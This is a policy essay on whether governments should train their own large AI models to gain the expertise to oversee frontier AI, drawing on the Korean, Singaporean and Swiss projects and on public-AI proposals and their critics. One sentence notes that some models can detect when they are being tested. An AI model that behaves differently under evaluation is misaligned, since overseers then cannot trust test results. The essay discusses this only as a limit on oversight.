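# Should governments train their own large AI models to understand frontier AI?

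## What does it mean for a government to train its own large model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data, such as web text, code and images, so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, are the best known. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and private companies make almost all of them. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, universities 15 and governments two. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that no Western government had a secret team building very large general models, and that governments were too far behind the frontier to know how to regulate it.

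Several governments have paid for national models, and the European Union has begun to regulate the companies at the frontier. Some researchers and politicians now argue that a state can oversee those companies only if its own people have trained a large model. Their critics answer that governments can learn enough by testing the companies' models, for much less money. Both sides talk about a government "building a model", but the phrase covers very different projects. They range from projects in which public employees would face most of the decisions that a frontier company does to projects that would teach the state hardly anything about training.

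### From data to deployment

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model does something useful.

Staff first decide which text to collect, what to filter out and in what proportions to mix the rest. They measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The effects of these choices can be counterintuitive. Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, reports in its guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that adding scientific papers can make a small model worse, because their narrow style is so unlike the general text that models learn best from. A German team's report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), lists each source with its token count and the number of times it was used in training. It also lists sources that the team considered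 but left out. Law also limits the mix. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments whose writers include builders of the Singaporean and Swiss national models, says that data owners in Southeast Asia raised their prices after some well-known copyright lawsuits.

The team then has to design the model, deciding how many parameters to use, how to connect them, how to cut text into tokens, and how long a passage the model should handle at once. Teams can settle few of these questions on paper, so they train small versions, change one thing at a time, and keep a change only if it helps. Lu and colleagues call the burden on an inexperienced team at this stage a "design tax".

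Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes pretraining the largest of the team's six models on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses most of the computing power, so the team settled the main questions beforehand with small experiments. During the run, staff mostly monitor whether the prediction error is falling as it should and whether a sudden spike points to a bug, and they decide whether to continue. Lu and colleagues report that Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while pretraining the largest Llama 3 model, and that failures of the chips or their memory caused more than half. Hugging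 Face's team restarted a run after a trillion tokens. Many developers follow pretraining with a shorter stage, called mid-training, on more carefully chosen text.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training shapes how it behaves, reasons and uses tools. Staff give it good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the successes (reinforcement learning). They must decide what counts as success, which requests the model should refuse and when it should admit that it does not know. The Abu Dhabi team trained a separate specialist version for each of five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, and merged the five into one model. They then trained the merged model on a last round of examples to close gaps that tests had revealed. All this took 13.3 days of running time. According to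 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of labour. During 2025 a growing share of the gains in ability came from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Evaluation, the testing of a finished model for its abilities, risks and behaviour, usually comes next, though developers run similar tests from the start. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a fully open American model, describes the benchmarks its developers assembled to guide their choices while the base model was still in training. The Singaporean team found no good tests for Lao or Khmer and had to write its own.

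When they deploy the model, staff choose which filters to put around it, which tools it may use and how to watch for misuse. They also choose whether to publish the weights or keep them private and offer access to the model. Publishing the weights makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### What "building" can mean

Only a team that trains from scratch, starting with fresh parameters, faces all of those decisions.

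Continued pretraining means training someone else's pretrained model further on new data, often text in a national language. Singapore trained Meta's Llama on about 200 billion more tokens to make a 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. By comparison, the makers of Switzerland's Apertus, which has the same number of parameters, pretrained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. The Singaporean team chose the new data and worked out how to blend it in, but inherited the design and most of the model's knowledge from Meta. A team in that position also cannot fully inspect what it has inherited, since most open-weight models come without a full account of their training data.

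Post-training an open-weight model is a smaller job still. Staff work on the model's behaviour and leave most of its pretrained knowledge unchanged. They learn nothing first-hand about why pretraining runs fail, but they practise the stage that has produced much of the recent progress, so they do not necessarily learn less than they would from a larger project.

A ministry can also run a model that someone else trained, either on its own machines or through a supplier. It may connect the model to its own files, but it does no training itself. Lu and colleagues class the simplest of these arrangements as buying.

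Adaptation is far more common than training from scratch. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) covers 1,845 models that Korean developers published between January and August 2026. Only 14.9% started from a Korean foundation model.

South Korea's science ministry has had to decide publicly what counts as building a model rather than adapting one, because it runs a competition to produce a national foundation model. In January 2026 it disqualified Naver Cloud, one of the favourites. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry required each team to train its model end to end from newly initialised weights. Naver had used a pre-trained image-processing component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, so its model failed on originality despite passing the benchmark tests.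 In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University objects that the ministry should care about the right to modify and run a model independently, whoever trained its parts. That seems right if the aim is independence from suppliers, but the ministry's rule is better suited to building expertise, because a team that borrows trained weights skips the work of producing them.

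### Who counts as "the government"

Lu and colleagues define government building broadly. A ministry or agency can develop a model with its own staff. A national laboratory, publicly funded institute or university can develop one with public money and a good deal of autonomy. The state can also work through a company that it owns, controls or can steer by contract. This breadth does no harm when the purpose is to decide how a state should obtain AI for its services, because the state gets a model it can use whoever builds it.

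Expertise does not transfer easily, because what people learn from training a model stays largely in their heads. Pretraining teams are also small. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, with a few more for each further speciality. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years. A regulator that employs such people can consult them directly, and it can perhaps borrow them from a university, but it gains very little if they work for a company it is supposed to oversee.

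South Korea's science ministry started and funded the national project, but company-led consortia do the training. ETRI, a government-funded research institute, joined a consortium led by the AI arm of the games company NC, but the ministry eliminated that consortium in the first round. To judge how the teams had developed their models and how original the work was, the ministry had ten outside specialists from industry, universities and research institutes read the technical reports and training logs. A government can therefore sponsor several large models at once and still use outside experts to evaluate them. That may be a sensible way to run a competition, but it is weak evidence that funding models builds expertise inside the state.

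Governments cannot easily recruit people with hands-on experience of building frontier systems. Klyman and colleagues argued in 2024 that even leading American universities had too little computing power to give students that experience, which left industry as the place to learn. A government that wants these people must hire them from companies, train them itself or work closely with a public body that trains them.

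### What an overseer has to know

An official who oversees frontier AI must first judge whether companies' claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit partly as outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. If a company says it filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, access to the records helps only if the reader knows what a thorough filter looks like and what such filters usually miss. This knowledge is scarce outside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers know little about how developers make, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally.

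Overseers also need to know what a new model can do. Britain's government finds out by testing models, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Testing is the most direct way to find out, but pre-release results do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

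Then there is the question of which rules are workable. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains it, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable, and so subject to stricter duties, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, meaning 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A standard approximation makes the arithmetic easy:

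training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little under the threshold. Singapore added 200 billion tokens to Llama, just over 1% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta had used and far below a third. It is harder to know whether such thresholds track anything that matters. If modest post-training can add a lot of ability, a company can change what a model does without coming close to either threshold, so someone at the regulator has to notice the change.

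Finally, governments need foresight. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should know when to restrain development before anyone builds a system that is catastrophically dangerous or can automate AI research, but concedes that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches rules under which companies would tell the government about planned frontier training runs and, eventually, submit a case that each run is acceptably safe. An official reviewing such a case would have to judge the training plan, because there would be no model to test yet.

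### Four reasons to build

A government programme to build a large model usually has more than one aim, such as gaining expertise, improving public services, becoming independent of foreign suppliers or creating a competitor to the leading companies. South Korea's programme began in June 2025 and aimed both to build sovereign capability and to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By October 2026 the science minister was also describing it as a way to spread AI through industry and the public sector, and the government had planned a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Fear of losing access to foreign models also sped up a push for a Korean cybersecurity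 model (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*).

Different aims require different projects. To provide public services in a neglected language, continued pretraining of a good open-weight model is often enough. A government that wants independence needs secure rights over the weights and machines to run them on, and one that wants to compete needs scale. Singapore came closest to building a model to gain expertise. Lu and colleagues give in-house skill at training language models as the main motive for SEA-LION, alongside a strategic position in generative AI. But skill at building models may or may not help someone whose job is to check the work of other developers.

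The subject here is the expertise needed to oversee frontier AI. A government's other aims matter where they change what gets trained, who trains it and what those people learn. A model trained to build this expertise would not have to be very good, and the public would not have to use it. But the people who trained it would have to go on to work on oversight, and what they learned would have to apply to much larger models.

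## Who proposes government-built models, and why?

Most people who want governments to build large models are worried about who controls AI. They want the state to train a model that the public can use and whose behavior the public can influence. When they discuss government expertise, they usually describe it as something the state needs before it starts, and only occasionally as something it would gain by training a model.

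### A public option

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for government-built models since 2023. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), they called on the United States government to fund and direct the development of models that anyone could reuse. They call this a "public option", a term from American health policy for a government insurance plan that competes with private plans without replacing them. The public model would set a baseline for price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match to win customers.

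In *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) propose a federal agency called the Centers for AI Services, by analogy with the one that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Congress would fund the agency, which would develop and maintain foundation models and offer them at a reasonable price to all American consumers. Researchers, small businesses and even large corporations could build on them. They had in mind an agency closer in size to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a yearly budget of $1.65 billion, than to OpenAI, which had fewer than 800 employees at the time.

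The agency could hire contractors for computing power and leave specialised products to private firms, but its own staff would make the design decisions, from choosing the training data to deciding whose interests come first when the model might do harm. The staff would learn a lot about training by making those decisions, but Sanders and colleagues want the decisions in public hands so that voters and their representatives can influence them.

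Schneier and Sanders mostly assume that the government already has the expertise to build a model. In 2023 they wanted a programme "guided by technical expertise housed in federal agencies". Their 2024 essay cites space observatories, nuclear weapons and particle colliders as evidence that federal agencies can manage complicated technical work. They come closest to saying that the government would learn by building a model in 2023, when they argue that licensing one from a company would give the public no detailed insight into its inner workings or training procedures. Building a model would give insight into that model, which might also help officials to judge OpenAI's or Google's models, but Schneier and Sanders do not make that argument.

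Two other passages suggest that Schneier and Sanders never meant public AI to teach regulators. In 2024 they and Eisen conceded that strong regulation, if it came quickly, might remove the urgent need for public AI, but it would make the need more urgent if the purpose were to teach regulators. In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, they advise regulators to pay less attention to technical matters such as a model's size and capabilities, and more to the choices of the people and organisations behind it. A regulator who followed that advice would need less of the knowledge gained by training a model, although it is hard to judge, say, a company's choice of training data without knowing the alternatives. They treat expertise as a side benefit, much less important than democratic control, access and competition.

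### Public AI as infrastructure

The Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and policy specialists, credits Schneier and Sanders with the phrase "public AI" but defines it more broadly in its white paper *Public AI*. A project counts as public AI if everyone can use it free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over it, and its funding and ownership keep it a public good permanently. States would have a leading role, but non-profits and open-source developers could also build parts of public AI.

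A government could pay for shared resources, such as computing power, datasets or foundation models. It could also run a complete service, from the computers to the product people use, much as the BBC does in broadcasting. Brandon Jackson, who co-wrote the white paper, has proposed a "British AI Corporation" of this kind, one of several British schemes. In 2024 the network knew of no complete public AI service. State investment, philanthropy or partnerships with companies could cover the initial cost, and modest usage fees could cover the running costs, with subsidies for disadvantaged groups.

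The fourth of the white paper's six reasons for public AI is government expertise. The paper argues that states have let their technical capacity decline so far that public servants who want to work with technology spend their time supervising payments to contractors. Regulators struggle to keep up with companies that know more and move faster. Public AI projects would train technologists who could later move to regulators, the civil service and private AI firms, which the paper calls a "virtuous revolving door".

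This is the clearest statement of the expertise argument in any of these proposals, and it takes up one page out of more than thirty. The authors do not say how many people would move, or why they would choose a regulator over a company that could pay them far more. They also chart the parts of an AI system that the public sector could provide. The chart lists Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) as a public auditing service, on a separate row from public models, so the authors apparently did not think a state had to build a model before it could audit one.

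Some of the same people then addressed machine learning researchers in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, first posted in 2025. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing a model's weights does not give most people a model they can use. Someone has to run it on expensive machines, connect it to tools and keep improving it, and the companies that do this keep what they learn from users. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money for post-training, data and deployment as well as pretraining. Governments, national laboratories, public utilities, universities and non-profits would host the models, and researchers and local communities could adapt them. Governments could start by redirecting money they already spend on buying AI.

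Tan and colleagues also argue that regulation alone can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. In 2023, Vincent and other colleagues had presented public AI as both an alternative and a complement to regulation. Tan and colleagues are also concerned about oversight, pointing out that outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims without access to its training data and post-training methods, and that developers make some decisions that matter for safety before post-training begins.

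Their remedy is openness, which a government could secure by making access for auditors a condition of public funding. Auditors could then examine at least one large model from beginning to end. They would still be reading other people's records, though, since a university or a non-profit might have done the training, and the private models at the frontier would stay closed. Tan and colleagues list digital sovereignty, innovation and the chance to invest in shared infrastructure and safety as benefits for governments, but they do not mention expertise.

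### A public model at the frontier

A public option could do its job without being one of the best models. Sanders and colleagues approvingly cite a Taiwanese government model that had received a little over $7 million. By then, a single training run for a competitive model already cost more than $100 million, by Schneier and Sanders's estimate.

Ezra Klein, a columnist at the New York Times, made a more ambitious suggestion on 31 May 2026. He writes in *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands* that perhaps the public should directly control at least one frontier-level model. He gives the idea one hedged sentence in a long column and does not say which body would build the model or who would pay. Public control could equally mean buying a model. He then raises a more modest possibility, in which the government buys computing power and makes it affordable for universities and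 public agencies.

The rest of the column is about what AI could do for the public. Klein wants researchers to use it on rare diseases, the tax authority to offer an assistant that works through people's returns with them, and the government to guarantee a market for companies that solve public problems. He thinks policies to prevent harm are essential, but treats them as a separate topic that has already had plenty of attention. He does not cite government expertise as a reason for his proposals, even as a side benefit.

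Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that ownership would give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. They noted that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and has not made them greener. They recommended taxes to share the wealth and a public option to influence the technology.

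The senator's plan would at least give the government another way to learn about the companies from the inside, through equal representation on each company's board. Government directors could see unpublished plans and safety decisions, though they would need technical staff to understand them.

By August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders were prepared to go much further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose that the United States turn the two companies into public agencies if investors conclude that they are worth little. They doubt that the companies can make a lasting profit. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. The best models behave much alike, which pushes prices down, and open-source and Chinese developers a few months behind give theirs away.

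Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, funded and overseen by Congress. The part that runs the computers would operate like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. Staff would earn pay in line with the civil service, and those who found it too low could leave. They expect this to produce open models without advertising, fewer duplicate training runs, and a shift in aim from artificial general intelligence to usefulness.

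This does not quite contradict what they wrote in June. They objected to the senator's plan because valuable shares would corrupt the government's judgement, and here the shares would have lost most of their value. But a government that ran two frontier developers would still have a related conflict of interest, because it would have to oversee its own laboratories while regulating their competitors.

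Nationalisation is the only proposal that would bring experienced frontier developers into the state all at once. Schneier and Sanders call the companies' scientists and engineers remarkably talented, but value them for their products and don't discuss what they could teach a regulator. Many of these employees would leave because of the pay rule if any private laboratory was still hiring.

Others want governments to act without waiting for the market. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman calls for public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have argued for publicly built models on national security grounds. Both arguments are closer than Klein's to an overseer's concerns, but Ackerman wants the state to control AI, which it could do without its officials understanding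 the technology.

### The case against state provision

A week later, Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, answered Klein in the Washington Examiner with *The government has no business in AI*. He argues that government is fairly good at running programmes with well-defined rules, such as sending out Social Security payments, but bad at producing commercial services quickly. The federal tax authority recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that private companies have almost stopped using. Healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, failed at its launch after years of preparation. He concludes that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished.

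A government-built model would also be expensive. The government would have to bid for scarce chips and even scarcer engineers against the world's richest companies. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and later administrations might insist on union labour or American-made equipment. Someone would have to decide which sources the model should rely on and which values it should reflect. Nighohossian expects these choices to depend on who is in power, so one administration might favour the Wall Street Journal and the next the New York Times.

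The advocates had answered much of this before he wrote, and they concede a good deal about quality. Schneier and Sanders accepted in 2023 that a public programme might produce worse models more slowly, but thought broader access justified this. In June 2026 they admitted that Switzerland's Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks, though they rate it far above them for transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law. Tan and colleagues call the models from Europe's largest current project unremarkable compared with the leading open-weight families. They add that earlier European projects each had too small a share of public computing time to train a frontier model. These weaknesses matter little for a public option meant to set a standard for openness, but they are a serious problem for Klein's frontier-level model.

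Proponents answer the charge of government incompetence by listing public successes. Tan and colleagues name GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that the later Webb telescope was decades late and billions of dollars over budget, but say that private firms have such failures too. The comparison with telescopes is weaker than it looks, because a space telescope does useful work for years and no competitor launches a better one every few months. Schneier and Sanders themselves say that a frontier model loses its value within a few months.

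Proponents say less about political interference. Sanders and colleagues warn that the country cannot scrap and rebuild an essential technology every four to eight years, and call for institutions that act in good faith. In their book, Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that people may not trust their government to control AI, but argue that voters have more say over a government than over a company. Tan and colleagues suggest spreading the work across public utilities in many countries. That might limit what any one government could do to a shared model, but it would not stop a president from pressuring an American agency.

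A second critic, Adam Thierer, opposes public ownership more generally. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in AI companies would end up choosing the firms and technical approaches themselves. He prefers broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations. Even if he is right about ownership, officials would still have to learn about frontier AI to write and enforce those regulations.

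Both critics object to a government that supplies AI to the public or owns the companies that do. Their objections about obsolescence and political bias would mostly not apply to a model built only to teach officials, since it would not have to compete or serve the public. Nighohossian's example of the tax authority might even support building such a model, since the Public AI Network says that kind of weakness arises because governments stopped doing technical work themselves.

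His point about engineers is harder to answer. A government can't train a model without some experienced people, and the companies will want to hire the staff those people teach as soon as they know enough to be useful. The white paper proposes attracting such people with meaningful work in the public interest, but it does not say what the government would pay them.

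## What could training a model teach that testing one does not?

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on public AI, compares it with other things a government can do about AI, such as regulation, trade policy and research grants. The first advantage it lists is practical experience, which public bodies gain by building and running models but not by regulating from a distance. Most advocates of public AI treat this expertise as a side benefit. Vincent, Bau and colleagues write that "there is no replacement for actually building AI", and they think this holds even where a government supervises AI companies as closely as it does private utilities.

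Vincent and colleagues make this claim in one paragraph of a short paper. They give no example of an official who regulated better after training a model, and some forms of public AI they have in mind would rely on contractors, who would then get most of the experience. Still, research on how organisations learn supports much of what they say and can be used to strengthen their argument.

### The argument for learning by building

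The strong version has five premises:

1. To oversee frontier AI, officials have to judge how companies train their models as well as what the finished models can do.
2. Some of these judgements take knowledge that people acquire only by training models.
3. Officials cannot rely on the companies for this knowledge, because the companies have a stake in the outcome.
4. A public training programme would give the knowledge to people who work on oversight or advise those who do.
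5. The longer a government waits, the more it has to spend to catch up.

A government that wants to oversee frontier AI should start training models itself. Vincent and colleagues concede that a public model could become irrelevant if it cannot compete with private ones, but say it may still develop the government's expertise.

The idea that some knowledge comes only with practice is old. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and weapons designers' recollections that designers depend on tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and which is not in documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concluded that if design work stopped and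 no younger generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and making them again would be partly like inventing them afresh.

Training a large model seems to require a lot of knowledge that isn't written down. Lu and colleagues say that many of the most effective training techniques are proprietary or poorly documented. But AI developers publish far more than bomb designers do. Hugging Face's guide, for example, explains much that a newcomer would otherwise have to learn from a colleague.

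A second body of work explains why doing research might help someone who only wants to understand other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mainly on what the firm's people already know, because people learn new things by connecting them to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming. A firm that does its own research therefore gets new findings and also gets better at using everyone else's.

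In the model that Cohen and Levinthal build on this idea, a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to absorb. If anyone could absorb it without special expertise, the firm's own research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity. For a regulator, the outside knowledge is what companies send it, such as technical reports, accounts of incidents or arguments that a training run is safe. Whether the regulator needs to have done similar work depends on how hard those documents are to understand.

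Cohen and Levinthal's theory is about firms that want to innovate, and overseers have a different aim. The theory gives a government good reason to have its own laboratory, but it does not favour training over testing. A team that writes tests, runs open-weight models and tries to break their safeguards is also doing research and building up related knowledge.

Lu and colleagues argue that a government that delays training models builds up "capability debt". The ability to develop models accumulates through hands-on training, data pipelines, partnerships and lessons from failure, so a government that waits will find it harder and more expensive to catch up, even though computing gets cheaper. Cohen and Levinthal describe a more extreme version called "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, partly because it no longer knows enough to notice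 the developments that should make it reconsider its decision.

The debt's eventual size is unclear, and Lu and colleagues do not estimate it. They also point out that falling costs and better open models can make it rational to buy now and build in a few years. Part of what an early team learns will be out of date by then, because training methods change quickly. The lessons of a single project may not last either. Cohen and Levinthal cite a psychologist's suggestion that if learners stop practicing one kind of problem before they have reliably mastered it, little carries over to the next. The argument about debt therefore supports continuous work, perhaps on a small scale, more than it supports one large national model.

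### Four judgements an overseer might face

Whether officials need to have trained a model depends on what they have to decide. Suppose a company reports using slightly less computing power in training than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under an annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company can estimate this figure from the hardware (how many chips ran for how long) or from the model's architecture. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An official who has both kinds of information can use one method to check the other.

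Outsiders have done this for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model whose reported training cost struck many people as too low. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* starts from two published numbers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million chip-hours in total. At 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second each, the chips could have done at most 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the run used about 23% of their theoretical capacity. This is plausible because large training runs rarely reach 50%. Epoch AI concluded that the reported numbers were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

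It is easy to overestimate V3's training compute, because the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for any one token. An official who put the total into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold, when the right answer is a third of the threshold. An official can learn about the difficulty with complex architectures by reading *Training compute thresholds*, a study that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Commission's research service.

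It is harder to know what a figure leaves out. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that its costs exclude earlier research and small-scale experiments. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. At the top of that range, DeepSeek's total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold if all of it counts in law. Someone who has planned a training budget would think to ask about this, but so would someone who had read the literature. An official with documents and some numeracy can judge whether the figure is plausible, but needs the company's records to find out whether the company counted its chip-hours honestly.

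Evaluators are the right people to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, since a model's score partly measures memory if it has already seen the questions and answers. They can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops, or give the model half of an old question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If they have access to the training data, they can search it for the questions directly. People who have trained models know better where to look, because a test question can also get in through text that another model generated or through post-training examples that somebody wrote to resemble the test. A search for exact wording will miss both.

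Vincent and colleagues point out another difficulty with testing from outside. Companies reveal very little about what stands between the user and the model, such as prompt filters or several models working together, so even carefully collected results can mislead. This is a good argument for access to the companies' systems, but a government that trained its own model would still not learn what OpenAI puts around its models.

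Training experience matters much more when an official asks whether a company could have applied a safety measure earlier in development. Suppose a model has learned a lot of dangerous biology, and the company relies on a filter to block questions about it. The official may ask whether the company should have removed the material before pretraining. Tests can show how well the filter works, but not what the model would have been like without the material, how much harmless biology it would have lost, or how much it would have cost to sort through trillions of tokens.

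The company will have answers to all of this, and somebody has to decide whether they are good. If researchers have published the relevant experiment, an official can read it. If not, someone has to train two versions of a smaller model that differ only in their training data, and judge whether the result would hold for a much larger one. Pretraining teams run such comparisons routinely, but an evaluator who has never trained a model would struggle even to specify the experiment. Post-training measures are easier to study because the official's staff can try them on an open-weight model.

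Judging the failures that companies report also takes some training experience. A company might tell a regulator that a run crashed, or that a model behaved badly because of a bug it has since fixed. Some of these reports are easy to check. Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Daily hardware failures are therefore normal in a run of that size, and a regulator should question a company that reports none.

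It is much harder to tell whether a sudden jump in the prediction error came from a faulty chip, bad data or a mistake in the code. An investigator would have to read the logs, and people who have watched many runs know what each cause usually looks like, which is the tacit knowledge the argument depends on. Even so, a public team would not see everything a frontier company sees. Lu and colleagues say open-source training software may be good enough for smaller models but lags far behind commercial systems on frontier-scale runs, so public and company teams probably meet different failures.

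### Clark's advice to Britain

In July 2023, Britain had just set up its Foundation Model Taskforce, with a reported budget of about £100 million. In *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark advised it to concentrate on testing. He thought its top priority should be the ability to put any question to any frontier model, and that an API, an interface through which a company lets outsiders use its model, would be enough for about 90% of this work. He advised the taskforce to run a model itself mainly when no such interface existed, for instance if the weights had leaked. His next priorities were tests for dangerous misuse and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

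Clark's staffing plan adds up to 15 to 20 people. Five engineers would set up and run the models, one would maintain the tests, and five to ten researchers and other specialists would write new ones. Nobody would train a large model. Clark wrote that the taskforce did not need training skills, because training is far more expensive and "instantly pushes you into the speculative and barely documented side of AI".

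Clark still wanted government to do technical work. He warned that officials who can't do it themselves get "brainwashed" by industry or produce vague papers that nobody can apply. Testing models is also learning by doing, and it costs much less than training them. Clark expected the taskforce to learn a lot from it. In hundreds of conversations, he had found that policymakers assumed good tests already existed for things like fairness or biological risk. A team that tried hard to write such tests would learn how bad the existing ones were and could tell ministers.

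Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that the taskforce would test, though he wrote in a personal capacity while on paternity leave. His plan would have given Britain more power to check Anthropic's claims than it had before, and his reasoning about cost does not depend on who he is, even if a sceptic might suspect that AI companies prefer regulators who cannot question how they train their models.

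Under this plan, his team could have checked a compute figure and looked for leaked test questions, but nobody on it could have judged whether a company should have filtered its data earlier or whether its account of a failed training run made sense. This gap hardly mattered in July 2023, when the EU's AI Act was not yet law and the urgent task was to find out what the models could do. It matters more if companies have to justify their training plans to a regulator.

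His remark about documentation could also be used to argue for learning by doing. If nobody has written down how to train a frontier model, officials can't learn it from reading, and Cohen and Levinthal's model implies that an organisation's own research is most valuable in such a field.

The reply is partly right. Some of what developers know is undocumented because it is hard to put into words, and a government team would learn some of it by training a model. But companies keep other knowledge secret because it is valuable, and training a public model does not reveal it. Lu and colleagues advise governments to follow methods that have already worked in published papers and open models, and to avoid uncertain innovations. This is sensible, but a team that did so would get good at using published methods and learn little about the unpublished ones that put a company ahead. Cohen and Levinthal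 also warn that learning by doing, which makes people better at what they already do, may narrow what they know. A team used to one way of training could misjudge a company that had found another.

To learn the companies' secrets, a government needs a legal right to see their records, or former employees who can explain how such companies work. Training experience would then help its staff understand what they see. Someone who has mixed training data, for example, can read a company's training recipe and notice what is odd about it. This experience is therefore much more useful to a government that already has access than to one that doesn't. Clark was probably right to put access first, even if he was too quick to rule out training skills.

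### Learning by talking

People may also be able to pick up tacit knowledge without doing the work. The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise. They argue that someone who spends long enough with practitioners can come to understand a practice well enough to make technical judgements as good as theirs, even without being able to carry it out.

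One of their examples is close to what an overseer does. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether the project could safely scale up from a 40-metre prototype to four-kilometre machines, at a cost of about $100 million. Collins, relying on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, said the team did not yet understand the sources of noise well enough. Barish answered that the prototype had almost reached the necessary precision and that the rest was engineering. The debate shows that an outsider could follow a technical dispute and argue it with a project's director, but not that his judgement was as good as Barish's.

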